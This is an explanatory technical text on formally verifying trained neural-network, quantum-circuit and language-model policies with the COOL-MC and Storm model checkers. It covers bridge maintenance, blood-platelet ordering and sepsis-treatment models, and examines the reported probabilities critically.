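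*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies the same idea to text. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a distribution over thousands of candidates. The paper's tool keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping when they cover a chosen share of the probability or reach a maximum number, and sends the rest to a terminal state. With Google's Gemma model, reaching a share of 0.9 takes three tokens on average.

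They could have rescaled the remaining probabilities, but preferred to keep the numbers the language model produces. But if every step keeps 90% of the probability, only about 35% is left after ten tokens. The results are exact for the truncated process and give only bounds for the model's actual text.

### Leaving several actions open

Another way to get bounds is to stop after the first stage and not merge the actions, as COOL-MC does for the taxi with an imprecise fuel gauge. A policy that allows several actions in a state is called *permissive*. The bounds hold for every policy that uses only the allowed actions, whatever probabilities it gives them. A softmax policy allows every action, so the bounds are those of the full model, which for Crazy Climber are again 0 and 1.

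Permissive policies are more useful when each state has only a few candidate actions, for example when they come from a group of networks that mostly agree. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to imitate an optimal taxi policy. For a shift of five jobs, 82 of them induced the same chain and always finished. They took five of these networks and made the shift longer:

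| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Network 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Permissive, maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The permissive policy allows any action that at least one of the five networks chooses. Its MDP has 6,209 states, compared with 72,064 in the full model, and still contains a policy that finishes every shift, even with ten jobs.

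Gross and colleagues describe the permissive policy as outperforming both the single networks and the majority vote. But the last row is a best case that assumes the right network's action is picked in every state, and someone would have to extract that policy from the MDP before a taxi could use it. With seven or more jobs, the minimum is 0, because always following network 1 is one of the permitted policies. The bounds are then 0 and 1, as on Crazy Climber, and the gain comes from finding a good policy in a much smaller model.

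### A quantum circuit as the policy

In 2025, Gross introduced QVerifier, a method that applies the formula for the stochastic chain to policies made from quantum circuits. Gross revised the work in 2026.

A *qubit* is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Measuring it gives 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities that depend on the qubit's state. A quantum circuit changes the states of several qubits through a series of operations called *gates*. Some gates have parameters that training can tune like a network's weights. Gross's example circuit has four qubits and 24 such parameters. It encodes the state of the environment in the qubits, applies the gates and measures the qubits. A softmax then turns the average measurement results into action probabilities.

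A quantum computer would have to estimate these averages by running the circuit many times. As with simulation, an error of 0.01 would require about 18,400 runs, and building the chain requires such estimates in every state. QVerifier instead simulates the circuit on an ordinary computer and computes the *density matrix*, a table of numbers that determines the probability of every measurement result. The action probabilities therefore have no sampling error.

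This works only for small circuits, because each qubit doubles the number of rows and columns in the table. Four qubits need 16 of each, while 20 qubits need about a million of each, or about a trillion entries. Gross acknowledges that there may be little reason to run a circuit on a quantum computer if it is small enough to simulate, and that verifying a large one takes too much computation.

Gross trained one quantum policy and one ordinary network for each of three environments: Freeway, Frozen Lake and a small game called Ski. Each policy trained for 10,000 rounds with the same algorithm. In Ski, the skier starts in state 1 and has to reach state 6 by going left in odd states and right in even ones.

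| Query | Quantum policy | Ordinary network | States | Time, quantum (s) | Time, ordinary (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the other side | 0.621 | 0.7 | 496 | 84 | 4 |
| Frozen Lake: reach the frisbee | 0.03 | 0.04 | 17 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake: fall in at cell 7 from the top row | 0.124 | 0.061 | 8 | 1.19 | 0.05 |
| Ski: reach the goal | 0.437 | 0.45 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The ordinary networks did better on every query, but Gross was testing the verification and did not try to train good policies. On Frozen Lake, both trained policies performed very poorly. An agent that picks all four directions with equal probability reaches the frisbee with probability 0.014, while the best possible policy reaches it with probability 0.824. The random agent falls into the water at cell 7 with probability 1/21, or about 0.048, and both trained policies fall there more often.

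Both policies induce chains of the same size, as expected when every action has a positive probability. On Frozen Lake, the chain again contains all 17 states, including the three holes that the deterministic network never reached. The quantum policies take longer to check because the tool simulates the circuit in every state, which takes about 0.17 seconds per state on Freeway.

### Adding noise to the circuit

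Real quantum hardware makes errors, and these change the action probabilities. QVerifier can apply a mathematical model of the noise after each gate. It then calculates new action probabilities from the altered density matrix and builds a new chain. The rest of the procedure stays the same. Gross tested four standard types of noise at increasing strength:

- *Bit-flip* noise swaps 0 and 1. It lowered the probability of reaching the goal in all three environments.
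- *Depolarising* noise pushes the qubits towards complete randomness and did the most damage.
- *Phase-flip* noise changes a property of the qubits that an immediate measurement would not show, although later gates can make it matter. It slightly improved the Ski policy.
- *Amplitude damping* models the loss of energy. At low levels, it raised the Ski policy's success probability to 27% above that of the ordinary network, but at higher levels the benefit disappeared.

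Errors can help the Ski policy because it had plenty of room for improvement. Its chain has 7 states and 12 transitions, which fits a game where the skier must make five correct choices in a row and crashes after any mistake. In such a game, a success probability of 0.437 means that the policy chose correctly about 85% of the time. Noise in the circuit improves the result when it happens to shift the action probabilities in the right direction. It could not improve an optimal policy, because it affects only the choice of action, and no choice of actions can beat the full model's maximum.

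If the 27% increase is relative to the network's 0.45, the noisy policy succeeds with probability 0.57. Success takes five correct choices in a row, so its probability can exceed one half only if each correct action is more likely than the wrong one. An agent that always took the noisy policy's most likely action would therefore reach the goal every time, a much larger improvement than the noise produced.

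Gross suggests using such results to choose hardware. If a policy stays safe up to a depolarising rate of 0.05, for example, a device with a lower error rate should be good enough, provided its noise matches the model. On physical hardware, some of the noise is unknown, so the chain is only an approximation. The method also excludes noise that changes over time, because the action probabilities must depend only on the current state.

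If the noise level is known only to within a range, the transition probabilities become ranges too. Storm can analyse such models, called interval MDPs, which Volk and colleagues cover in their tutorial. The analysis would give lower and upper bounds on the policy's success probability for the whole range of noise levels.

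## Bridge maintenance: a chain whose size depends on the question

The same Freeway network induced a chain of 496 states for one query and 272 for another, because the second query is settled before the chicken has crossed the road. The difference is much larger in a bridge maintenance study that Gross published in March 2026, in which a trained network chooses maintenance for three bridges. The induced chain has 27,856 states when the query is whether a bridge ever fails, but only 5,174 when it is whether one ever gets into poor condition.

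### Three bridges, one budget

Each bridge has a condition from 0 to 9, the scale that American inspectors use. A 9 is excellent, 4 or less is poor, and 0 means the bridge has failed. Each year the network chooses one of four measures for each bridge: nothing (cost 0), minor maintenance (1), major maintenance (2) or replacement (4). The name of a joint action lists these choices, numbered 0 to 3, so `a1_1_2` stands for minor maintenance on bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance on bridge 3, at a total cost of 4.

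The bridges share a budget of 10, which resets every four years without carrying over unspent money. A full budget covers 63 of the 64 joint actions, all except replacing three bridges at once. By a hand count, 45 joint actions are affordable when 6 is left, and ten when 2 is left. With no money left, the only option is to do nothing.

The state consists of the conditions of the three bridges, the remaining budget, the year within the budget cycle, the year overall and a flag for the start. The first step randomly sets each bridge's condition to 7, 8 or 9, giving 27 equally likely starting points. A run ends when a bridge fails or after 20 years.

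Because the year is part of the state, `F "failed"` covers exactly 20 years without a step bound. The chain also never returns to a state it has left, so value iteration reaches the final values after about 20 rounds and avoids the slow convergence that can make other results inaccurate.

The network has four hidden layers of 512 neurons and was trained with PPO for 10,000 simulated runs. PPO produces a stochastic policy, but Gross defines the checked policy as deterministic, so it presumably takes the most likely action in each state.

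### The construction, line by line

The paper prints the algorithm that COOL-MC follows. It starts with an empty chain, calls a procedure on the initial state and passes the finished chain to Storm. Slightly simplified, the procedure is:

```
build(s):
1  if s is already in the chain,
      or s is not relevant for the query: return
2  add s to the chain
3  attach the labels of s
4  a = the action the policy chooses in s
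5  for every next state t with Tr(s,a,t) > 0:
6      copy the probability Tr(s,a,t) into the chain
7      build(t)
```

Line 1 tests whether a state is already known and whether it is relevant. The first test saves a lot of work because many different histories lead to the same conditions with the same budget in the same year. The second makes the chain depend on the query. Line 3 attaches the labels that the model defines, such as "failed", and any that the user adds. The tool runs the network only in line 4.

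Lines 5 to 7 copy the environment's probabilities for the chosen action and continue from each next state. The procedure follows one possible history of the bridges to its end before starting another, whereas the Frozen Lake construction worked through a list. The order of exploration does not affect the finished chain.

From the initial state, line 5 finds the 27 starting points. After that, a bridge without maintenance either keeps its condition or loses one point, so three such bridges have at most 2³ = 8 joint outcomes. The finished chain for the failure query averages 8.2 transitions per state. The full model averages about 325 per state because it includes the outcomes of every affordable action.

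Once the query is settled on a run, later states on that run are irrelevant and can be ignored, as on Frozen Lake. For `F "failed"`, the query is settled as soon as a bridge fails.

Taken literally, line 1 returns from a failed state before line 2 has added it, so the chain would have no failed states and its failure probability would be 0. A working builder has to add the state and give it a loop to itself before returning. Storm's developer documentation calls such states terminal and describes a function that derives them from the formula.

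### Four questions, four chains

Gross built a separate chain for each of four queries:

| The network ever lets | Probability | States | Transitions | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a bridge become poor (4 or less) | 0.3616 | 5,174 | 31,494 | 6.5 |
| a bridge become critical (2 or less) | 0.1191 | 13,766 | 100,444 | 20.1 |
| a bridge fail (0) | 0.0355 | 27,856 | 227,468 | 51.1 |
| the budget reach 0 | 0.00000117 | 27,033 | 216,187 | 56.6 |

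The full model has 156,579 states and 50,915,203 transitions.

Counting the possible combinations of bridge conditions nearly reproduces the size ratios between the first three chains. For the query about poor condition, exploration continues only while all three bridges are at 5 or above, which allows 5³ = 125 combinations. For the failure query, it continues while they are at 1 or above, which allows 9³ = 729, so the ratio is 17%. The chains also contain the states at which exploration stops. Including those gives 6³ = 216 and 10³ = 1,000, a ratio of 22%. The actual ratio, 5,174 to 27,856, is 19%. For critical condition, the two counts give 47% and 51%, and the actual ratio is 49%.

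The budget query hardly shortens the exploration, because the policy rarely reaches a budget of 0. The chain for this query omits only 823 of the failure chain's states, those that a run can reach only after the budget has run out.

The drop from 156,579 states to 5,174 has two causes. Fixing the policy reduces the number by a factor of 5.6, and asking about poor condition instead of failure reduces it by another factor of 5.4. The second reduction isn't due to the network, since a tool can also stop early on a full model. The first probably comes from the budget. The conditions depend mostly on chance, like the obstacles on the collision grid, but the remaining money depends on what the policy spends. A single policy will therefore reach a given set of conditions in a given year with only a few different budgets.

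A small chain built for one question shouldn't be reused for others, because it can give wrong answers. In the chain for poor condition, no bridge drops below 4, so the query `F "failed"` would return 0 instead of 0.0355. Storm's documentation warns that terminal states derived from one formula may interfere with checking another. The failure chain, however, contains everything needed for the other three queries. Building it once would have taken less than a minute, while the four separate runs took 134 seconds. Storm's builder also accepts a list of formulas, so a user can specify all the questions in advance.

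### How far the network is from the best policy

A bridge in the network fails within 20 years in 3.55% of runs, which would meet the paper's example requirement of at most 5%. Since a bridge's condition drops by at most one point a year, every run with a failure first has a poor bridge and then a critical one. Dividing the probability of each stage by that of the stage before it gives the share of runs that get worse. About a third of the runs with a poor bridge go on to have a critical one, and about 30% of those end in a failure.

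On the full model, the minimum probability is 0 for all four queries. This is unsurprising for the budget, because a policy that spends nothing never runs out of money. The result for poor condition is more informative, because it means that some policy keeps every bridge at 5 or above for 20 years in every possible run. That policy also has a probability of 0 for critical condition and for failure. The query `Pmin=? [ F ("any_poor" | "budget_empty") ]` would determine whether a policy can do this without ever spending its last unit of budget.

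Gross describes the network's failure probability as slightly above the minimum. This seems to understate the difference, since the minimum is zero and failure means losing a bridge. The comparison also ignores spending. The safest policy may use the whole budget, while training rewarded the network for saving money, because each year earns $1-c/12$, where $c$ is the cost of the joint action. A fairer comparison would use the lowest failure probability among policies that spend no more than the network does on average. Storm can handle such trade-offs with multi-objective queries, which Volk and colleagues include in their tutorial.

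The reward also gives the agent no reason to avoid a failure in the last year. A step that ends the run earns nothing, whether a bridge has failed or the 20 years are over, but the query still counts the failure. The network does seem to choose riskier actions towards the end. When Gross rebuilt the chain with a false year as input, so that the network always behaved as if it were in the last four years, the failure probability rose to 7.5%. With the correct inputs, `P=? [ F ("failed" & year>16) ]` would give the part of the 3.55% that falls in those years.

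The failures could come from the reward or from the training. To find out which, one could also compute the policy that maximises the reward, which is feasible for a model of this size, and check how often it loses a bridge. If that policy also fails in about 3.5% of runs, longer training will not help and the reward has to change.

### What the chain adds when the full model fits in memory

The minima came from the full model, so Storm can solve this problem outright and return a policy that never loses a bridge. Anyone who trusts the model and only wants to maintain these three bridges should use that policy instead of the network.

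The network's own failure probability of 0.0355, however, comes only from the chain.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* argues that a network has an advantage over a policy computed by Storm, which is tied to the states of one model, because a network can also respond to inputs that the model did not contain. For example, the bridge network can run with a budget of 11, but a table of best actions computed for a budget of 10 has no entries for it. When Gross ran the network with the larger budget, the probability of an empty budget fell to less than half its previous value. A network may still handle a new input badly, so one has to check this by building a new chain for the changed model.

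The other reason is that the full model grows faster than the failure chain as bridges are added. At 16 bytes per transition, the full model takes about 0.8 GB and the chain less than 4 MB. Adding a fourth bridge with the same budget would give about ten times as many states, twice as many outcomes per action and about three times as many affordable actions. By this rough estimate, the full model would need nearly 50 GB, three times the memory Gross had available. The chain would still need less than 100 MB and take around ten minutes to build.

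### Constructed deterioration rates

Gross warns that the transition probabilities and deterioration rates are artificial and that readers should treat the absolute figures with caution, so these probabilities are not forecasts for real bridges. Only the rates for conditions 4 to 7 come from earlier work, a 2019 model of a single bridge by Wei and co-workers, in which the rates describe stay cables rather than whole bridges. Gross added the slow decline from conditions 9 and 8 and the rapid decline from 3 to 0.

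The invented rates for conditions 3, 2 and 1 affect the failure probability most, because a bridge has to pass through all three conditions before it fails. They affect the probability of reaching poor condition much less, because a bridge can become poor without having been in any of those conditions.

If the published minimum of 0 is exact, it depends only on which transitions exist, as on Frozen Lake, and not on the rates. If every measure left some chance of losing a point, a run of bad luck could take a bridge from 7 to 4 under any policy, and the minimum would be above 0. So at least one measure in the model must prevent further decline with certainty. That is optimistic, because no real repair is so reliable. In a more realistic model, the network would probably compare better with the best policy.

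### When the budget does not cover the network's choice

The network may choose a joint action that costs more than the remaining budget. COOL-MC then takes the first available action in alphabetical order. In the bridge model this is always `a0_0_0`, which costs nothing. If 2 units are left and the network chooses `a1_1_2`, which costs 4, the rule cancels all maintenance for that year, even though the budget would have covered the minor maintenance on bridges 1 and 2.

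The verified figure of 3.55% therefore applies to a deployed system only if it uses the network with this same rule. If the agency that runs the bridges instead took the network's highest-ranked affordable action, or asked an engineer, it would be following a different policy with a different failure probability.

The numbering of the actions can also affect the result. If it were reversed, with 0 for replacement and 3 for doing nothing, the same rule would spend as much as possible. With 5 units left, it would replace bridge 1, carry out minor maintenance on bridge 2 and leave no budget for bridge 3. The model checker could then return a different number, even though the network and the physics of the bridges would be the same.

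COOL-MC has a setting that penalises unavailable choices during training, which should make them rarer but cannot rule them out. In Gross's later work, where a language model writes a network's weights, the prompt includes the replacement rule so that the weights it writes can account for the rule.

### Asking about behaviour with action labels

PCTL formulas describe states, so on their own they cannot refer to the actions the network chooses. But a deterministic policy chooses exactly one action in each state, so the tool can label each state with the name of its action.

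Gross did this for the 27,856 states of the failure chain. The most common label is `a1_1_2`, in 33.6% of states, followed by `a2_2_2` with 9.0% and `a2_2_0` with 4.1%. These are shares of states, not of years, so rare states count as much as common ones.

The query `P=? [ F "a2_2_2" ]` gives the probability that the network ever orders major maintenance on all three bridges. `P=? [ !"a2_2_2" U "any_poor" ]` gives the probability that a bridge becomes poor before the network orders this. Labels can also define rewards. If every state labelled `a1_1_2` carries a reward of 1, the expected total reward is the average number of years in which the network makes that choice.

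The label `a0_0_0` appears in no state, and Gross concludes that the policy always carries out at least some maintenance. This is hard to reconcile with the budget. The failure chain includes states with no money left, where the only affordable action is to do nothing, and it continues past them to the 823 states that the budget query leaves out. The money may run out only just before the budget renews, in which case maintenance would still be affordable because the model refills the budget before charging for that year's work. Otherwise, the labels must record the actions the network chose before the rule replaced them, and the conclusion does not follow, because the chosen maintenance may have been unaffordable and never carried out.

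The same doubt applies to Gross's reading of the tiny probability of an empty budget as a sign of conservative spending. A network that regularly chooses actions that exceed its remaining budget can also have a very low probability of reaching exactly 0. For example, choosing `a1_1_2` every year would cost 16 units over four years. A network that did this from a full budget would have 2 units left after two years. The rule would then replace its third choice with `a0_0_0`, and the budget would stay at 2.

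The tool could resolve this by adding a label, such as "overruled", to every state in which it had to replace the network's choice. `P=? [ F "overruled" ]` would then give the probability that this ever happens, and a reward of 1 in those states would give the average number of years in which the bridges go without the maintenance the network chose.

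## Platelet ordering and sepsis treatment: hospital policies

Two hospital studies with COOL-MC, from February and March 2026, use real data, whereas Gross invented some of the deterioration rates in the bridge model. In one, a neural network orders blood platelets, and the demand figures come from a Dutch blood bank. In the other, a network chooses sepsis treatments in a model that researchers built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients.

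### Ordering platelets

Doctors give platelets to patients with cancer or heavy bleeding, and a donated unit keeps for only about five days. *Blood platelet production with breaks* puts typical waste at 15–20% in the United States and Western Europe. Ordering less reduces waste but makes shortages more likely. Haijema, van der Wal and van Dijk modelled the problem as an MDP in *Blood Platelet Production* (2007), and Gross wrote a modified version in the PRISM language.

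A state consists of the weekday, the number of units with one, two, three, four and five days left, the pending order, and the half of the day. The bank can hold 30 units, and each unit stands for four real packs of platelets.

Each day has two steps. In the first, the network orders platelets, and stock and order together can't exceed 30 units. It can't order at weekends. In the second, the model draws the day's demand from a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. Mean demand ranges from 1.75 units on Saturday to 8 on Wednesday. The bank hands out its oldest units first, then discards any unused units that are on their last day. The order arrives the next morning.

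The network has three hidden layers of 256 neurons. It trained with PPO for 25,000 simulated runs, with a penalty of 5 for each missing unit and 1 for each expired one. The verified probabilities cover 200 steps, which is 100 days:

| Within 200 steps | Network | Best policy | States in chain | Transitions in chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stock reaches 0 | 0.029 | 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5,209 | 41,987 |
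| The stock reaches 30 | 0.0105 | 0 | 5,115 | 40,770 |

The full model has 1,684,220 states and 20,369,593 transitions, so the chains contain about 0.3% of its states. As with the taxi, most of the state depends on the policy's earlier orders, because the stock is past orders minus demand.

### Counting back from the deadline

The query for an empty stock is `P=? [ F<=200 "empty" ]`. To answer it, the model checker doesn't have to solve any equations. It starts with the situation at the deadline, when no steps are left. A target state then has value 1 and every other state has value 0. For each additional step, the tool applies the transition probabilities once to every state outside the target:

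$$x^{(k)}_s=\sum_{s'}P^{\pi}(s,s')\,x^{(k-1)}_{s'}$$

Here $x^{(k)}_s$ is the probability of reaching the target from $s$ within $k$ steps. Target states keep the value 1.

Take a small store whose stock is *high*, *low* or *empty*. From high, it stays high with probability 0.7 and drops to low with probability 0.3. From low, it returns to high with probability 0.6, stays low with probability 0.2 and runs out with probability 0.2. Three rounds give:

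| Steps left | High | Low | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.284 | 1 |

The last value for high, for example, is 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.114.

This is value iteration with the number of rounds fixed by the query, so the tool can't stop too early and the only errors come from rounding. For the platelet chain, 200 rounds take about 8.4 million multiplications, which a laptop finishes almost at once. The same computation covers every shorter deadline, since round 150, for example, gives the answer for a bound of 150 steps.

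Adding a step counter to the state, like the year in the bridge model, would have the same effect but could multiply the number of platelet states by about 200.

### Why "ever" is the wrong question

As on Crazy Climber, a query without a step bound does not show how large the risk is. For the small store, it returns 1 from both high and low. If better ordering cut the chance of running out from low to 0.02, the query would still return 1, but the probability of running out within three steps from high would fall from 0.114 to 0.0114.

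Similarly, the blood bank eventually runs out of platelets with probability 1, even under the best policy. It has at most 30 units on Saturday morning, and no more arrive until Tuesday. Demand for 15 or more units on both weekend days is extremely unlikely but possible, and would leave the bank with none on Monday. This risk returns every weekend, whatever the policy. Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* gives the general theorem that if a chain is certain to visit a state infinitely often, it is also certain to visit every state reachable from there infinitely often.

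However, a bounded probability is hard to interpret without its bound. Gross varied the bound from 150 to 400 steps, and each extra 25 steps raised the probability of an empty stock by 11.2% on average. A constant risk per step would raise it by about 10%. At a constant risk, a 2.9% probability over 100 days becomes about 10% over a year and 66% over ten years.

### What "empty" and "full" leave out

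The figure of 0.029 is the probability that a run enters an "empty" state, not the probability that a patient goes without platelets. Suppose the bank starts Wednesday with 6 units, orders 8 and faces a demand of 10. It is 4 units short, but Thursday starts with the 8 new ones, so the run never enters an "empty" state. The stock can reach 0 only after a day without an order, such as a Saturday or Sunday, so the figure doesn't include shortages on other days.

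The best policy's value of 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ seems to depend on shortages that the query ignores. The storage limit restricts how much a bank that is well stocked on Friday can order for the weekend. By a hand calculation, a policy that starts every Friday with at least 10 units has a probability of at least 7 × 10⁻⁷ of running out over 14 weekends, more than 2,000 times the best policy's value. To reach that value, a policy has to start Fridays with fewer units and accept the ignored shortages.

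Whether the bank is full is also a poor measure of waste, because a bank could throw platelets away every day without ever being full. Stock and order together can't exceed 30, so the stock reaches 30 only after a day when the network ordered up to the limit, nobody needed a unit and nothing expired.

Reward queries would measure shortages and waste directly. The training penalty already contains the expected numbers of missing and expired units. With a separate reward structure for each, `R=? [C<=200]` would return the expected total over 100 days. One could then compare the network with the simple ordering rules in *Blood platelet production with breaks*, which cut shortages at a Dutch blood bank from 1% to 0.1% and waste from 20% to 1%.

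The choice of label also affects a what-if test. Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6, which changed the action in 11.8% of the states. The probability of an empty stock fell only from 0.029 to 0.0287. Gross concludes that the network orders 14 units when stock is plentiful. That may be true, but the query would miss many of the shortages that smaller orders cause, because an order of 6 keeps the next morning's stock above 0 just as well as an order of 14.

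Gross also asked how often the stock runs out without warning. With `stock` as the total number of units, the query `P=? [ stock>=5 U<=200 "empty" ]` returns 0.015. The algorithm stays the same, except that states with one to four units keep the value 0. Gross infers that about half of the stockouts come suddenly and that the other half follow a gradual decline that would give staff time to react. But the query excludes any run in which the stock was below 5 earlier, even if it recovered weeks before the stockout. The share of sudden stockouts is therefore at least half and could be much higher.

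### A sepsis model made of counts

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built a model of its treatment from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012. They largely followed a procedure that Komorowski and co-workers had published in 2018:

1. Cut each patient's stay into blocks of four hours and describe the patient in each block by 47 numbers, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values.
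2. Group similar blocks with K-means, a clustering algorithm. Each group becomes a state. With three extra states for survival, death and the end of the run, the model has 716.
3. Sort the doses of intravenous fluids into five levels, and do the same for vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The combinations are the 25 actions.
4. Count what happened next.

The last step produces the transition probabilities. If $C(s,a)$ is the number of times that clinicians chose treatment $a$ in state $s$, and $C(s,a,s')$ is the number of times that the patient was in state $s'$ four hours later, then

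$$Tr(s,a,s')=\frac{C(s,a,s')}{C(s,a)}.$$

If clinicians gave a dose 50 times in some state and 10 of those patients moved to a particular next state, that transition gets probability 0.2. Choudhary and colleagues used only treatments that occur more than 20 times in a state, and gave any other treatment the average effect of the permitted ones.

For model checking, Gross added an initial state that leads to each other state with a probability equal to the share of patients who arrived in that state. The computed survival probability is therefore an average over all incoming patients.

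### A network that matches the best policy

On the full model, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 under the worst policy to 0.8751 under the best. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* reports that the trained network also reaches 0.8751. Choudhary and colleagues report 0.78 both for a policy that imitates the clinicians and for one that picks treatments at random.

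Random treatment does so well because the model contains only treatments that clinicians gave regularly. Treatments that no doctor would consider are missing from the data, so 0.633 is not the result of the worst possible care.

The match with the optimum is expected from how Gross trained the network. It first learned to copy the best policy Storm had computed. Then, during PPO training, a *shield*, a filter that overrides the network, replaced every suboptimal choice with an optimal one. The check confirms that the network retained what it had copied. The five learning algorithms that Choudhary and colleagues tested without such help reached between 0.79 and 0.86.

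The chain has 717 states, as many as the full model, but only 35,045 transitions compared with 112,821. Each state has about 49 possible next states on average, so a patient can move to many different states after treatment. The full model has about three times as many transitions as the chain, which suggests that it has only about three distinct treatments per state, not 25.

In the full model, a patient enters a state of severe organ dysfunction (the worst quarter on a standard score) with probability at least 0.4428 under any policy. The sepsis study calls this largely unavoidable, but some patients presumably arrive in such a state, and the query counts them too. Restricting the query to patients who arrive in better condition would separate those who deteriorate later from those who were already severely ill.

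The study also found that the network relies mainly on the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours and much less on the patient's condition. The fluid amount was the most important input in 93.4% of states.

### How an error in the model reaches the result

Model checking treats every transition probability as correct. Suppose that in state $s$ the model gives too much probability to next state $t$ and too little to $u$, each by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Correcting the error changes the result by about

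$$n_s\,\varepsilon\,(x_u-x_t),$$

where $n_s$ is the average number of visits to $s$ in a run, and $x_u$ and $x_t$ are the probabilities of reaching the target from the two next states. The delivery robot visits the halfway point in 70% of its runs. If its chance of success from there is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the result drops by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, from 0.86 to 0.72.

Errors in the same direction add up over a run. A run under the best sepsis policy takes about 11 steps, so if the correct model shifted 0.005 of probability from survival to death at each step, the overall probability of survival would fall by 0.055, to 0.82.

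In *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) compute the effects of parameters on a model's result as derivatives, for models with over a million states and thousands of parameters. Their method can identify the parameters with the largest effect, which are the ones most worth measuring more precisely.

#### Rare treatments that happened to go well

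Choudhary and colleagues also built the sepsis model from the same patients with a lower threshold, which included treatments that occurred more than 5 times instead of more than 20. Survival under the clinicians' policy hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.77, but survival under the best policy rose from 0.88 to 0.96. The researchers suspect that the best policy exploits rare treatments that happened to be followed by good outcomes.

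A treatment that clinicians rarely used can have a perfect record by chance. Suppose a treatment leads to survival with probability 0.75 and clinicians gave it to six patients. All six survive with probability 0.18, and the model's estimated success rate is then 100%. If a state has ten such treatments, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 86%, and an optimal policy picks that one. After 21 uses, the probability that a given treatment has a perfect record is only 0.002.

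The higher threshold reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. 0.8751 is probably still too high, because Storm checked the network on the same counts it learned from. A fairer test would be to verify the network on a second model built from other patients. The network could run in that model because it takes the 47 numbers as input.

Another option is to replace each estimate with an interval. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to choose the intervals so that they contain the true model with high probability. They come from the same inequality that gave the number of simulation runs. With 21 observations, it puts a single probability within 0.30 of the estimate at 95% confidence, and the intervals must be even wider to cover every probability at once. The bounds on survival might well be too wide to be useful.

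#### Errors that more patients would not fix

Clinicians also see things that the 47 numbers leave out. Suppose that half the patients in a state are visibly sicker than the rest. The sicker patients survive with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.9, whether or not they receive a certain drug. If doctors give the drug to 80% of the sicker patients and 20% of the others, survival will be 66% with the drug and 84% without it. Withholding the drug would then look better in the model, however many patients it included.

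The sepsis network's most common choice, made in 32.4% of states, is to give neither fluids nor vasopressors. The counts alone can't show whether withholding both helps patients or whether the untreated patients were already healthier. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) tested this kind of confounding in a simulated nine-hour treatment. A model averaged from the data predicted the next step well, but its error grew quickly over several steps.

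The length of the runs is another sign of trouble. Under the clinicians' own policy, runs average 9.2 steps in the model and 13.3 in the records.

#### Seven demand rates

The platelet model has far fewer numbers to get wrong, because its rules for ageing and issuing stock are arithmetic and seven average demands determine all its probabilities. An error in one of these averages affects many transitions, but the analyst can change that number and repeat the check. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses such shared parameters to obtain much tighter bounds from data than separate intervals for every transition give.

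Small errors in the demand estimate still matter, because running out is rare. If the bank has 12 units for the weekend and none expire, it runs out with probability 0.0055. If average demand is 10% higher, the probability doubles to 0.011.

The model draws demand from a Poisson distribution in units of four packs, with an average of 5 units on Tuesdays. The standard deviation is the square root of the mean, or about 2.2 units, which is 9 packs. If demand for single packs followed a Poisson distribution with the same average of 20 packs, the standard deviation would be only 4.5 packs. Counting in fours keeps the model small, but it makes demand twice as variable and probably raises the computed risk of running out.

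## Language models that choose the actions

The sepsis and platelet networks take numbers and return a score for each action, whereas a language model takes and returns text. Translating each state into text and the model's reply into an action lets the model also choose one action per state, which is all that building the induced chain requires. In October 2025, Gross and colleagues extended COOL-MC in this way and checked five small language models on Frozen Lake, the taxi and the stock market.

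### Encoder, model and parser

The policy has three parts. An *encoder* $I$ turns the state into a prompt, the language model $f$ produces a reply, and a *parser* $O$ extracts an action from the reply:

$$\pi(s)=O(f(I(s)))$$

If the reply contains no valid action, the parser returns a default action or raises an error.

The Frozen Lake prompt describes the 4×4 grid, the positions of the frisbee and the holes, and how each direction changes the position number. It also specifies that a move succeeds with probability 0.33 and that the agent otherwise drifts sideways. It then gives the agent's current position and an instruction to reply with only the name of the next action. Only the position number changes from state to state.

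The encoder also determines how much of the state the language model can use. The taxi prompt contains the taxi's coordinates, its fuel level, the location of the gas station and an instruction to avoid running out of fuel, but nothing about passengers. On a 5×5 grid with fuel levels from 0 to 10, there are at most 275 different prompts, so a tool could store each reply and reuse it in every state with the same prompt.

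A parser can misread a reply without anyone noticing. For example, a parser that takes the first direction it finds will read "going up wastes fuel, so down" as up, and the count of invalid replies will not include the mistake. The verified probability therefore applies to the prompt, the language model and the parser together. Rewording the prompt creates a new policy, which requires a new chain.

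### What a fixed seed does

A language model normally draws each token at random, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. Gross and colleagues gave every model the same *seed*, 42, which fixes the pseudo-random numbers used for the draws. The same prompt therefore always produces the same reply, so the policy is deterministic.

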